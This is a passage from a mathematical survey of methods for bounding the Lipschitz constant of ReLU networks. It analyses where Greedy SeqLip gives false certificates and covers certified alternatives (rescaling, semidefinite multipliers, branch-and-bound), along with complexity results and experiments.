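over all σ in the cube, for given vectors h_i. They build a two-layer network in which M_1 has the vectors h_i as its columns and M_2 is a row of ones. The masked product M_2 diag(σ) M_1 is then a row with the entries h_iᵀσ, and its squared length is the sum above. (The paper calls this sum the spectral norm, but it is the norm's square. The argument works either way.) They also assume that the matrix Σ_i h_i h_iᵀ has full rank. This makes the rows of M_1 independent, so every on-off mask occurs for some input and the maximum is L(f)². A fast way to compute L(f) would therefore solve the original problem quickly too.

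The maximum cut problem is a well-known special case. The task is to split n points, some of which are joined by lines, into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. The corresponding network has one hidden neuron per point. Each line becomes an input to the neurons of the two points it joins, with weight 1 for one neuron and −1 for the other. Each point also has its own input, which feeds only that point's neuron, with weight 1/n.

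In this network, a mask splits the points into those whose neurons are on and those whose neurons are off. A line contributes 1 to the squared length of the Jacobian if exactly one of its two neurons is on, and 0 otherwise, because two active neurons cancel. The points' own inputs add at most n · 1/n² = 1/n, which is less than 1 for two or more points, so rounding L(f)² down to a whole number gives the size of the largest cut. For a triangle of three points, the largest cut is 2 and L(f)² is 2 + 2/9, so L(f) is about 1.49.

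A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would give one for every problem in NP, proving that P = NP, which few researchers expect. But the theorem concerns the worst case. It does not show that the problem is hard for a typical trained network, and a brute-force search over 20 neurons is still feasible.

### Approximation and few inputs

Jordan and Dimakis showed that even approximating the Lipschitz constant of general ReLU networks with a known error is hard, at least when the distance between inputs is the largest coordinate difference or the sum of all coordinate differences. Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, they proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error factor much smaller than the size of the network's description. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, credit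 them and a 2025 paper with showing, without this hypothesis, that approximation within any constant factor is NP-hard for networks with three layers.

The difficulty with three layers comes from networks whose Lipschitz constant is zero. Let g be a two-layer network without offsets and let f(x) = ReLU(g(x)). If g is never positive, f is 0 everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is 0; otherwise the constant is positive. An algorithm that approximates the constant within a factor of 10, or even a million, must return 0 in the first case and a positive number in the second, so it would also decide whether g is ever positive, which is NP-hard.

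This argument depends on which masks can occur together in successive layers, so it does not apply to a single SeqLip factor, which contains only one mask and does not restrict it. Each factor may therefore have good approximations even though the true constant has none.

Researchers have also studied whether the exact problem is easy when the network has few inputs. The shortcut above takes roughly n^(d−1) steps, where d is the number of inputs. A running time of g(d) times a fixed power of the network's size, for some function g, would be much better, because widening the layer would then add little time. Complexity theorists believe that W[1]-hard problems have no such algorithm, and Froese and colleagues proved that computing the Lipschitz constant of a two-layer ReLU network is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs. If the number of layers can grow, the problem is NP-hard even for a constant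 number of inputs.

The proof by Froese and colleagues needs both positive and negative output weights. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana showed that the problem stays W[1]-hard even if every output weight is 1, there are no offsets, and each hidden neuron has at most nine nonzero weights, all integers.

Their result applies to exact SeqLip. For any two-layer network with one output, exact SeqLip is the length of the longest sum of a subset of the vectors a_j. This is also the true Lipschitz constant of the network Σ_j ReLU(a_j · x), whose output weights are all 1. Computing exact SeqLip is therefore W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, even though SeqLip does not account for which masks occur.

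Das, Froese and colleagues (2026) proved the same for many other measures of length in *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*. They also list three independent proofs of related results, one of them found by an AI pipeline. But the longest sum would be easy to find if the length of a vector were its largest absolute coordinate. For each coordinate, one would add up all the vectors that are positive there and, separately, all those that are negative there, then take the longest of these sums.

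With few inputs, an approximation is also easy. For two inputs, 100 evenly spaced directions always include one within 1.8 degrees of the best q, and the selection for that direction has a sum at least 99.95% as long as the longest. The number of directions needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, d. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana proved that this growth is hard to avoid. Unless W[1]-hard problems are easier than expected, no deterministic method can reach relative error ε in time g(d) times a fixed power of the network's size and 1/ε, whatever the function g.

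### Results that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis states that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula built from clauses of three terms. The papers discussed above assume the hypothesis, but in October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published its own refutation that month in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*.

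Theorems that assume the hypothesis still hold as conditional statements, but they no longer establish a limit on running time. Froese et al. and Das et al. used the hypothesis to show that enumeration in roughly n^d steps is essentially the best possible, and that argument no longer rules out faster exact searches. The same applies to the original theorem of Jordan and Dimakis, but not to the NP-hardness result for three layers.

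NP-hardness does not depend on the hypothesis, and P versus NP remains open. W[1]-hardness also still holds. Das and colleagues note that the hypothesis implies that W[1]-hard problems are intractable in the sense above. The converse does not follow, so refuting the hypothesis removes one argument for their intractability without disproving it.

### Gradient ascent on the mask

Greedy SeqLip replaces the exhaustive search with gradient ascent on the mask. Gradient ascent on the network's input would not work because, as Scaman and Virmaux point out, the Jacobian of a ReLU network is piecewise constant, so its norm has a zero gradient almost everywhere. Treating the mask as a free variable avoids this problem, because the factor changes continuously as the mask entries move between 0 and 1.

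The gradient has a simple form. Let p and q be the leading left and right singular vectors of A diag(σ) B. The norm is then

pᵀ A diag(σ) B q = Σ_j σ_j (Aᵀp)_j (Bq)_j.

A small change in the mask also changes p and q, but this has only a second-order effect on the norm, so entry j of the gradient is (Aᵀp)_j (Bq)_j. The factor (Aᵀp)_j is the weight with which neuron j contributes to the output direction p, and (Bq)_j is the signal that reaches the neuron when the input direction is q. Turning the neuron up lengthens the output if the two factors have the same sign, while turning it down does so if they have opposite signs, because the neuron's contribution then partly cancels those of the others.

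Each round of the search finds p and q by power iteration, moves the mask a step along the gradient, and clips any entry outside [0, 1] to the nearer endpoint. The paper doesn't specify a starting mask or a step size.

No step can lower the factor. Since p and q are unit vectors, the norm at a new mask σ′ is at least pᵀ A diag(σ′) B q. This bound equals the old norm plus the sum of each gradient entry times the change in its mask entry. After a step along the gradient, every term in that sum is zero or positive. The search stops when all mask entries with a positive gradient are 1 and all those with a negative gradient are 0. Many corners can meet this condition, and not all of them need to be global maxima of the factor.

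The factor's value at the mask where the search stops is at most its maximum over all masks, so Greedy SeqLip is never larger than exact SeqLip. L(f) is also never larger than exact SeqLip, but these two bounds don't determine whether Greedy SeqLip is above or below L(f).

### Keeping only 200 singular values

For layers too large for a full singular value decomposition, Scaman and Virmaux keep only the 200 largest singular values and their vectors. This discards about 95% of the singular values of a 4,096-by-4,096 layer.

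This truncation can lower a factor but never raise it. The rows of A diag(σ) B correspond to the singular values of layer k+1 and the columns to those of layer k, so keeping 200 of each leaves the top-left 200-by-200 block. A block's norm never exceeds that of the full matrix, so the truncated factor is too low or exact for every mask, and so is its maximum over all masks.

Truncation can miss the entire Lipschitz constant. In the first section's example, the matrix M_1 with rows (2, 2) and (−1, 1) followed by M_2 = (0, √2) had a Lipschitz constant of 2, which came entirely from the second singular value of M_1. If the method keeps only the first singular value, the result is 0, because u_1 = (1, 0) has no component on the second neuron, the only one M_2 uses. Keeping 200 singular values usually loses far less, but the truncated result alone does not show how much. Errors in power iteration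 add to the problem because they also tend to make norms too low.

### A certificate that fails

The two-layer network from the section on SeqLip, f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − 2 ReLU(x), shows that Greedy SeqLip can fall below the true constant. Its only factor is |σ_1 − 2σ_2|, whose maximum, reached at the mask (0, 1), is 2, the same as the true Lipschitz constant.

Suppose the search starts at a mask with σ_1 greater than 2σ_2. The expression inside the absolute value is positive, so the gradient is (1, −2). Each step raises σ_1 and lowers σ_2, so σ_1 stays above 2σ_2 and the gradient doesn't change. The search therefore ends at the corner (1, 0), whatever the step size, and returns 1. These starting masks form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1/2), which covers a quarter of the square.

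An underestimate by a factor of two produces a false certificate. Suppose a classifier chooses one class when the score 1 + f(x) is positive and the other when it is negative. At x = 0 the score is 1. If f has Lipschitz constant L, the score cannot fall to 0 within a distance less than 1/L, so each value of L gives a certified distance of 1/L.

| Method | Value for L | Certified distance |
|---|---|---|
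| AutoLip | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| Exact SeqLip | 2 | 0.5 |
| Greedy SeqLip, bad start | 1 | 1 |

Between 0 and 1, the score is 1 − 2x. It reaches zero at x = 0.5 and is −0.5 at x = 0.75. Both points are within the distance of 1 certified in the last row.

In this example, a search that starts with every neuron on, or with every entry at one half, finds the right answer. But such a start fails for another network with two inputs,

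f(x, y) = ReLU(x + 2y) + ReLU(x − 2y).

Here a_1 is (1, 2) and a_2 is (1, −2). With both neurons on, the sum is (2, 0), which has length 2. Both vectors have a component of 1 in the direction of this sum, so both gradient entries are positive and the search stops at once. With only one neuron on, the length is √5 ≈ 2.24, which is the true constant. If the 2s are replaced with 20s, the search still returns 2, but the true constant is 20.02. Larger weights increase the ratio of the true constant to the search result without limit, so multiplying the result by a fixed safety factor does not restore the guarantee.

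Repeating the search from random masks makes failure less likely. In the first example, the probability that ten independent random starts all fail is about one in a million. In the second, with 20s in place of 2s, a single random start almost always succeeds. For a wide layer, however, the share of starting masks that lead to the best corner is unknown, and even if many runs agree, they may not have found it.

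### How other papers describe the method

Scaman and Virmaux call Greedy SeqLip a heuristic, but their tables list its results under "Upper bounds". For AlexNet they use the more careful phrase "upper bound approximation".

Later authors have said more explicitly that SeqLip's answer can be too low. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, write that the greedy algorithm's bound "may underapproximate the Lipschitz constant". Jordan and Dimakis label SeqLip "Heuristic" in a table that labels several other methods "Upper". Latorre and colleagues write that SeqLip does not provide true upper bounds and "can not be used for robustness certification". This is right for the greedy version but too broad for the exact one, which gives a valid bound wherever the layers are narrow enough to search. Piat, Fadili and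 colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Evaluation of Lipschitz Constant Estimation Algorithms*, call the greedy result a "false" upper bound, meaning one that is intended to lie above the constant but isn't guaranteed to. They add that solving the maximization exactly would give a true upper bound.

The 2026 survey by Luo and colleagues presents SeqLip as an inequality, with L(f) on the left and, on the right, the AutoLip bound times the square-root factors from the theorem on singular vectors. It does not mention the greedy search there. Luo's 2025 thesis, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, gives the same formula. Both describe SeqLip as approximate, but readers can hardly tell from this that SeqLip isn't guaranteed to give an upper bound, because both also describe Fast-Lip as approximate, and Fast-Lip does give an upper bound.

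The inequality is correct. Its right-hand side depends on c_k, the largest overlap a mask can produce between u_k and v_{k+1}, which can be found without a search. For ReLU(x − 1) − 2 ReLU(x), both singular-value ratios are 0 and c_1 is 2/√10, so the formula gives √10 · 2/√10 = 2, the true constant. Greedy SeqLip can return 1 for the same network, so the output of a SeqLip program can violate the inequality, though a reader who knows only the survey's formula could reasonably assume that it always holds.

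### Whether the slack makes up for the error

One defense of Greedy SeqLip is that exact SeqLip is usually far above the true constant, because it allows impossible masks and splits the network into pairs. A search that falls a few percent short of exact SeqLip would then still end up above L(f). Experiments by Jordan and Dimakis support this. They computed the constant exactly for small networks with three hidden layers of 20 to 30 neurons, and found that SeqLip's estimate was on average 120% too high for a digit classifier and 99% too high for synthetic data. The search would have had to lose about half of SeqLip's value to fall below the true constant.

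Part of that excess arises because they computed the exact constant over a limited region of inputs, while SeqLip estimates a global one. Still, the reply is probably right for most deep networks trained in the ordinary way, where the slack is large and the search comes close to the maximum in the cases small enough to check.

It fails for two-layer ReLU networks whose first matrix has independent rows. For these networks, exact SeqLip equals the global Lipschitz constant L(f), so Greedy SeqLip is a lower bound on L(f). The digit classifier with 784 inputs and 128 hidden neurons from the section on SeqLip is such a network for almost all weights.

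Deeper networks can also have no slack. Piat and colleagues built test networks whose Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. Every layer has spectral norm 1 and maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction that the next layer stretches most. They also made all coordinates of these intermediate directions non-negative, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. An input along the direction that the first layer stretches most therefore keeps its length through the whole network.

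For these networks, L(f) and the AutoLip bound are both 1. Exact SeqLip lies between them, so it is also 1, and any shortfall comes from the search. The test should be easy, because each factor already equals 1 with every neuron on. The greedy solver still did visibly worse than a genetic algorithm, which evolves a population of candidate masks. Piat and colleagues had expected greedy methods to do exceptionally well. The genetic algorithm found values close to 1 on the smaller networks but became less accurate as the number of weights grew. Piat and colleagues conclude that SeqLip rarely gives the correct value unless a suitable solver does the maximization. They show only single runs on very unusual networks, which is too little to estimate how often the search fails in practice.

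The networks for which a certificate matters most often have the least slack to absorb a search error, because their designers try to keep the product of the layer norms close to the true constant L(f). Training that penalizes the Greedy SeqLip value could make search errors more likely, because the optimizer can lower the penalty either by reducing the true constant or by finding weights on which the search fails. Latorre and colleagues accept heuristic estimates as "a general sense of how robust a network is", but a certificate for a particular network needs a provable upper bound on the maximum for every factor.

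## Recovering a guaranteed bound for each pair of layers

Replacing every factor max ‖A diag(σ) B‖ with a number that is provably at least as large makes SeqLip's product an upper bound on L(f) again. As before, A = Σ̃_{k+1} V_{k+1}ᵀ, B = U_k Σ̃_k, and the mask entries lie in [0, 1]. The simplest such number is ‖A‖ · ‖B‖, the factor's share of the AutoLip bound. The methods below give smaller upper bounds on the factor, and different pairs of layers can use different methods.

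In the running example, ReLU(x − 1) − 2 ReLU(x), the weight matrices are A = (1, −2) and B = (1, 1)ᵀ. The only factor is 2, and ‖A‖ · ‖B‖ is √10 ≈ 3.16.

### Rescaling the neurons

Let D be a diagonal matrix with positive entries. Diagonal matrices commute, so D⁻¹ diag(σ) D equals diag(σ), and

‖A diag(σ) B‖ = ‖A D⁻¹ diag(σ) D B‖ ≤ ‖A D⁻¹‖ · ‖D B‖.

This holds for every mask and every D. Setting D to the identity matrix gives AutoLip's share, so the best D gives a result at least as good. Kuang and colleagues apply the same identity to all layers of a network at once. They point out that it only requires the activation's slopes to have size at most 1, so it also works for activations such as tanh, for which rescaling the weights would change the function.

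For a single pair, finding the best D is a convex problem in the logarithms of the d_j. The square of ‖DB‖ is the largest value of Σ_j d_j² (Bq)_j² over unit vectors q. For each q, the logarithm of this sum is convex in the log d_j, so its maximum over q is convex too. The same argument works for ‖AD⁻¹‖. Any local minimum found by searching over the logarithms is therefore a global minimum. Stopping the search early still gives a valid bound, as long as the two norms are computed with a method that approaches them from above, such as Gram iteration.

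In the example, the square of the bound is

(1/d_1² + 4/d_2²)(d_1² + d_2²) = 5 + d_2²/d_1² + 4d_1²/d_2².

Its smallest value is 9, at d_2² = 2d_1², so the best rescaling gives 3.

No choice of D can give less than 3, because the inequality also covers masks with entries between −1 and 0, and the mask (1, −1) makes the masked product 1 + 2 = 3. Kuang and colleagues describe the same effect for σ(μx) − σ(λx), where σ is an activation function and μ > λ > 0. The best bound is μ + λ if the slopes of σ can lie anywhere in [−1, 1], and μ if they can lie only in [0, 1].

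Measuring the mask from its midpoint removes this slack in the example. Every mask entry equals (1 + s_j)/2 for some s_j in [−1, 1], so the triangle inequality gives

‖A diag(σ) B‖ ≤ ½ ‖AB‖ + ½ ‖AD⁻¹‖ · ‖DB‖.

The first term, ½‖AB‖, is half the norm with every neuron on. Since ‖AB‖ is at most ‖AD⁻¹‖ · ‖DB‖, this centred bound is never worse than the bound from rescaling alone. In the example, the centred bound is ½ · 1 + ½ · 3 = 2, which is the exact value.

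The centred bound with the best D is exact whenever the masked product is a single number. This includes the ideal case from the section on misaligned singular vectors, where each layer has one nonzero singular value and the directions are random. In that case, for wide layers, rescaling alone lowers AutoLip's share to 2/π of its value. The centred bound lowers it to 1/π, which is the largest reduction that exact SeqLip can achieve.

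For slopes in another interval [α, β], the two factors of ½ become |α + β|/2, the absolute value of the midpoint, and (β − α)/2, the half-width. For GELU, these are 0.5 and 0.629. In the earlier example GELU(x + √2) − GELU(x − √2), ‖AB‖ is 0 and the best rescaling gives 2, so the centred bound is 0.629 × 2 ≈ 1.26, which is again the true constant.

### A semidefinite program with one multiplier per neuron

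Fazlyab and colleagues use the limits on each neuron's slope more fully. Let q be an input vector, z = Bq the signals that reach the neurons, and y = diag(σ)z the signals that pass through. Each y_j lies between 0 and z_j, so y_j(z_j − y_j) is never negative. Now choose a multiplier t_j ≥ 0 for each neuron, and suppose that some number ρ satisfies

‖Ay‖² + 2 Σ_j t_j y_j (z_j − y_j) ≤ ρ ‖q‖² for all q and y,

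including vectors y that no mask produces. If y does come from a mask, the sum over neurons is at least zero, which leaves ‖Ay‖² ≤ ρ‖q‖². The factor is therefore at most √ρ.

With T = diag(t), the condition means that the symmetric matrix with block rows (−ρI, BᵀT) and (TB, AᵀA − 2T) has no positive eigenvalue. Minimizing ρ under this condition is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard solvers can handle.

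For the running example, T = diag(2, 4) and ρ = 4 satisfy the condition, because

(y_1 − 2y_2)² + 4y_1(q − y_1) + 8y_2(q − y_2) = 4q² − (2q − y_1 − 2y_2)² − 2y_1².

The right side is at most 4q², so the bound is √4 = 2, which is exact.

The program is never worse than the best rescaling. Given any D, set T = ‖AD⁻¹‖² D². Then ‖Ay‖² is at most yᵀTy, so the left side of the condition is at most

2yᵀTz − yᵀTy = zᵀTz − (z − y)ᵀT(z − y) ≤ zᵀTz = ‖AD⁻¹‖² ‖DBq‖².

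The value ρ = R², where R = ‖AD⁻¹‖ · ‖DB‖, therefore satisfies the condition. The program is also never worse than the centred bound. Substituting y = (z + w)/2 shows that multiplying this T by ½(1 + ‖AB‖/R) allows ρ = ((‖AB‖ + R)/2)². In the example, the best rescaling gives T = diag(3, 6), and the extra factor of 2/3 turns it into diag(2, 4).

A solver's answer is only approximate, but any reasonable T yields a certificate. If 2T − AᵀA has only positive eigenvalues, the smallest valid ρ for that T is the largest eigenvalue of

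BᵀT (2T − AᵀA)⁻¹ TB.

For T = diag(3, 6) this is 5, and even that unoptimized choice gives a bound of √5 ≈ 2.24. So the user can take T from a solver that has not fully converged and compute ρ separately, using an upper bound on the eigenvalue.

Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, compute the multipliers from formulas instead of using a solver. Their simplest formula gives every neuron in a layer the same multiplier, which depends on a number c between 0 and 2. For the running example, the bound is √5.5 ≈ 2.35 with c = 1, the value used in an earlier method, and 2.08 with the best c, about 1.52. The best c differs between networks, so Syed and Hu recommend searching for it. Kuang and colleagues mention a drawback of equal multipliers, which is that rescaling neurons changes the bound even when the network's function stays the same. The bound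 does not change if each neuron has its own multiplier.

### Why the multipliers must be diagonal

Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a more accurate variant with extra multipliers for pairs of neurons, which make T non-diagonal. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) disproved the lemma behind this variant. The counterexample is a two-neuron tanh network whose output closely follows a cosine between −π/2 and π/2. The network's Lipschitz constant is about 1, but the variant accepts any positive number as an upper bound.

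The lemma fails because it requires two neurons' outputs to change equally whenever their inputs do. Neurons with different offsets can violate this, since one may be on while the other is off. In ReLU(x − 1) − 2 ReLU(x), both neurons' inputs change as much as x does. Strong coupling between them in effect forces σ_1 = σ_2, which excludes the worst mask, (0, 1), and lowers the bound towards 1, half the true constant. Luo's thesis still cites the disproved lemma for the set of allowed multipliers, so anyone implementing the program from that description should restrict T to diagonal matrices.

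### How large the error can be

The program with diagonal multipliers can overestimate the Lipschitz constant. For ReLU(x + 2y) + ReLU(x − 2y), it gives √(16/3) ≈ 2.31, while the true constant is √5 ≈ 2.24. This is the same network on which a greedy search from the all-on mask returned 2.

For a pair with one output, Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, proved that the program exceeds the exact factor by at most √(π/2) ≈ 1.25. Let c_j be row j of B multiplied by entry j of A. The squared factor is then the largest value of ‖Σ_j σ_j c_j‖² over on-off masks. Writing σ_j = (1 + s_0 s_j)/2 with signs s_0, …, s_n, each 1 or −1, turns this into

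¼ ‖Σ_j (s_0 + s_j) c_j‖²,

a quadratic function of the signs that is never negative. The relaxation replaces each sign with a unit vector and each product of two signs with an inner product. This can only raise the maximum. Wang and colleagues show that the resulting semidefinite program is the dual of the one by Fazlyab and colleagues, and the two have the same optimal value.

Turning the vectors back into signs shows how much the relaxation can add. Each vector gets a sign according to which side of a random plane through the origin it lies on. For unit vectors w_i and w_j, the product of the two signs has expected value (2/π) arcsin⟨w_i, w_j⟩. For a quadratic function that is never negative, a 1998 theorem by Yurii Nesterov implies that the expected value after rounding is at least 2/π times the relaxed maximum. Some mask must do at least as well as this average, so the relaxed value is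 at most π/2 times the squared factor. Taking square roots, the bound on the factor is at most √(π/2) times its true value.

This guarantee is for Euclidean length, the norm SeqLip uses. For perturbations measured by their largest coordinate, Wang and colleagues prove that the ratio is at most Grothendieck's constant, which is below 1.783. Both theorems assume one hidden layer and one output. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2017 proof that guaranteeing a ratio below √(π/2) for the Euclidean problem is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method can guarantee a better ratio unless P = NP.

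In SeqLip, the one-output assumption holds only for the last pair of layers, and only when the network has a single output or the bound is for the difference between two class scores. The guarantee weakens as outputs are added. If T_i and ρ_i satisfy the condition for row i of A alone, their sums satisfy it for all of A, so the ratio for m outputs is at most √(mπ/2). That is about 4 for ten outputs and 16 for 160. These limits may be far too pessimistic, but they show that the factor of 1.25 does not carry over to the inner pairs.

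Wang and colleagues also tested one-output networks for handwritten digits. With 16 hidden neurons, the product of norms was 13.94, the semidefinite bound was 8.801, and the exact factor, found by trying all masks, was 8.799. With 256 neurons, the product was 35.7 and the semidefinite bound was 18.59, while the largest of 200,000 sampled gradients had length 14.61. Trying all masks was infeasible for this network, but the theorem implies that the exact factor is at least 18.59/1.253 ≈ 14.83.

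### Adding back the discarded singular values

All these bounds also apply to the truncated matrices that Scaman and Virmaux use for large layers, but they then cover only the singular values that the truncation keeps. Suppose that F is a certified bound on the kept block. Let a and b be the largest entries of Σ̃_{k+1} and Σ̃_k, and let a′ and b′ be the largest entries that the truncation discards. The masked product consists of four blocks, whose norms are at most F, ab′, a′b and a′b′. As in the proof of the singular-vector theorem, the norm of the whole is at most that of the two-by-two matrix with rows

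(F, ab′) and (a′b, a′b′).

The correction fixes the estimate in the earlier example, where truncation lost the entire Lipschitz constant. In that example, M_1 has singular values 2√2 and √2, M_2 is (0, √2), and keeping one singular value gives F = 0. Truncation discards nothing from the second layer, so the corrected matrix is the single row (0, √2 · √2). Its norm is 2, which is the true constant.

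For inner layers, the square roots in Σ̃ make the correction larger. For example, with a = b = 1 and F = 0.5, the kept block is half of AutoLip's share. If the first discarded singular value is 1% of the largest in both layers, a′ and b′ are 0.1 and the corrected bound is 0.52. At 9%, the bound is 0.66. Above one third, the correction cancels the whole gain over AutoLip.

The discarded singular values also need upper bounds, but power iteration approaches them from below. One solution is to subtract the 200 computed components from the weight matrix and use Gram iteration to bound the norm of the remainder from above. This norm is at least the 201st singular value, even if the computed components are slightly wrong. The kept singular vectors still have to be accurate, because the block argument relies on them being exact.

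### Searching small layers completely

For narrow layers, exhaustive search remains an option. In the tests by Wang and colleagues it took 5.1 seconds for 16 neurons.

Branch-and-bound can reach the same answer without trying every mask. It works with partial masks, in which some neurons are on, some are off and the rest are free, and computes an upper bound for each. It repeatedly takes the partial mask with the largest bound and splits it into two masks, one with a chosen free neuron switched on and the other with it switched off. It drops any partial mask whose bound is no larger than the value of the best complete mask so far. Greedy search helps by quickly supplying good complete masks. The centred bound extends to partial masks. Its first term uses 0 or 1 for decided neurons and ½ for free ones, and its second term applies the rescaling only to the free neurons.

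For ReLU(x + 2y) + ReLU(x − 2y), greedy search finds a value of 2, and the centred bound over all masks is 3. Switching the first neuron off lowers the bound to 2.24, and switching it on lowers it to 2.92. Splitting the case where the first neuron is on gives two complete masks, (1, 1) with value 2 and (1, 0) with value √5 ≈ 2.24. The case where it is off cannot exceed √5, so the search ends with √5 as the exact factor.

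If time runs out, the largest bound still on the list is a valid upper bound. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) uses this property for whole networks built from piecewise linear functions, including max-pooling and activations that sort their inputs. It splits the input space instead of the set of masks, so it excludes masks that no input produces and converges to L(f) itself. Both searches take exponential time in the worst case.

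### Cost and the choice of method

| Bound on the factor | Value in the running example | Main computation for n neurons |
|---|---|---|
| AutoLip's share | 3.16 | two spectral norms |
| Best rescaling | 3 | convex search over n numbers |
| Centred rescaling | 2 | the same search and one more norm |
| Equal multipliers, best c | 2.08 | search over one number |
| Diagonal multipliers | 2 | semidefinite program with n multipliers |
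| Exhaustive search | 2 | up to 2ⁿ norms |

The semidefinite program takes much longer to solve as layers widen. Fazlyab and colleagues report 28 seconds for a network with 1,000 hidden neurons and 735 seconds for 3,000, which is roughly cubic growth. At that rate, a convolutional layer with 65,536 activations would take about three months, even if the matrices fitted into memory. Wang and colleagues needed 758 seconds to solve this program for 256 neurons and 4.1 seconds to solve their dual version. But the dual is a maximization, so a solver that stops early returns a value that is too low. A guaranteed bound still requires multipliers T that satisfy the original condition.

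Rescaling needs only spectral norms and their gradients. Kuang and colleagues did not try centring, but they compared rescaling with semidefinite programming on a digit classifier with three linear layers, treating the whole network at once. The product of norms gave a bound of 26.78. Rescaling lowered it to 21.94 in 31 seconds, and a sequence of semidefinite programs, one per layer, lowered it to 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds.

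The smallest of several upper bounds is still an upper bound, so for each pair one can compute AutoLip's share and any of the certified bounds above, then keep the smallest. The product of these minima is at least L(f) and never exceeds the AutoLip bound, even when a truncation correction is large. The comparison must exclude greedy values, because taking the minimum would select those that are too low.

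## How tight the estimates are in practice

Scaman and Virmaux tested AutoLip and SeqLip on three kinds of trained ReLU network: small fully connected networks with two inputs, convolutional networks that classify handwritten digits, and AlexNet. They could approximate the true Lipschitz constant well only for the small networks, so only those results show how far each bound exceeds it.

### Small networks with two inputs

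Scaman and Virmaux generated a smooth random function of two variables, sampled 15,000 points from it, and trained networks with 4, 5, 7 and 10 layers to reproduce it. Each layer had 20 neurons, few enough for an exhaustive search over masks, so the SeqLip values are exact. Because the networks have only two inputs, a grid search is also practical. It evaluates the Jacobian's norm at each grid point and returns the largest value.

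| Layers | AutoLip | Exact SeqLip | Grid search | AutoLip / grid | SeqLip / grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.04 | 21.47 | 6.56 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 72.87 | 7.1 | 18.9 | 10.3 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.51 | 45.3 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 1,126 | 144 |

SeqLip gives a lower estimate than AutoLip at every depth. The largest improvement is a factor of 7.8 at ten layers, presumably the "factor of 8" in the paper's conclusion. At ten layers, SeqLip's estimate is still 144 times the grid-search value. A cruder baseline, the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, is 7.3 million for the same network.

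Grid search gives a lower bound, because it can miss steep regions between grid points or outside the grid. Scaman and Virmaux consider it a very good approximation in two dimensions. It is probably least reliable for the ten-layer network, where the largest value at the data points was 10.04, compared with 17.1 on the grid. The steepest regions of that network are apparently small or far from the data, so the grid may have missed steeper ones, and the factor of 144 may be somewhat too high.

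The gap widens with depth because all four networks approximate the same function, whose steepness doesn't depend on the number of layers. From four layers to ten, the grid-search value grows 2.6-fold, while AutoLip grows 583-fold and SeqLip 115-fold. The geometric mean of the layer norms is between 2.3 and 2.7 at every depth, so each extra layer typically more than doubles AutoLip. The corresponding factor per layer for SeqLip is 2.0 to 2.4, so SeqLip also grows roughly exponentially, but slightly more slowly.

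### The gain per activation layer

A network with K linear layers has K−1 activation layers, and SeqLip has one factor for each. The (K−1)th root of SeqLip's total gain over AutoLip is the average gain per activation layer.

| Layers | Total gain | Gain per activation layer | Share of AutoLip's excess removed (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.54 | 1.15 | 27% |
| 5 | 1.84 | 1.17 | 21% |
| 7 | 2.26 | 1.15 | 21% |
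| 10 | 7.81 | 1.26 | 29% |

The last column uses logarithms because the errors multiply from layer to layer. At ten layers, AutoLip is too high by a factor of 1,126, which is 7.8 times 144. SeqLip removes the factor of 7.8, and log 7.8 is 29% of log 1,126. Subtraction would make SeqLip look better, because it removes 87% of the difference between AutoLip and the grid-search value, but its bound is still 144 times too high.

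These gains are far below the ideal factor of π per activation layer, which assumes random singular vectors and negligible singular-value ratios. Layer width explains only part of the shortfall. With 20 neurons, two random directions typically allow a mask overlap of about 0.42, so the ideal gain would be about 2.4 instead of 3.14.

The trained networks could not have reached the ideal gain of π per activation layer. SeqLip is never below L(f), so its gain cannot exceed the factor by which AutoLip overestimates L(f). That factor is at most 5.0 at four layers and 1,126 at ten, whereas the ideal gains are π³, or 31, and π⁹, or almost 30,000. A gain of only 1.7 to 2.2 per activation layer would remove the whole overestimate. The paper does not report the singular-value ratios or the overlaps for these networks, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from large ratios and how much from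 aligned vectors.

### How accurate the greedy search was

Scaman and Virmaux also ran Greedy SeqLip on the small networks. It matched exact SeqLip to the printed precision at 4, 5 and 7 layers. At 10 layers it gave 2,463.36, compared with 2,463.44 for exact SeqLip, an error of 0.003%.

The paper reports an error of at most 1% wherever the exact optimum can be computed, and elsewhere an error of at most 0.01% in all the simulations on small networks. These can both be true, since the first figure may cover additional tests, but the paper does not explain the difference.

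Both figures come from layers narrow enough for exhaustive search. They are good evidence that gradient ascent works on such layers after ordinary training, but much weaker evidence that it works on layers with thousands of neurons, where nobody can compute the exact maximum for comparison. They also don't include any error from keeping only 200 singular values, because these small matrices have at most 20.

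### Convolutional networks for handwritten digits

The second experiment used convolutional networks with 4, 5, 7 and 10 layers, each trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. The first layer has 32 channels, the next ones 64 and the second-to-last 128, and the last layer produces the ten class scores. Every layer except the last is followed by a ReLU. With 28-by-28 images, the first mask has 12 · 12 · 32 = 4,608 entries and the second has 1,600. That is too many for exhaustive search, so Scaman and Virmaux used the greedy search. They kept 200 singular values per layer.

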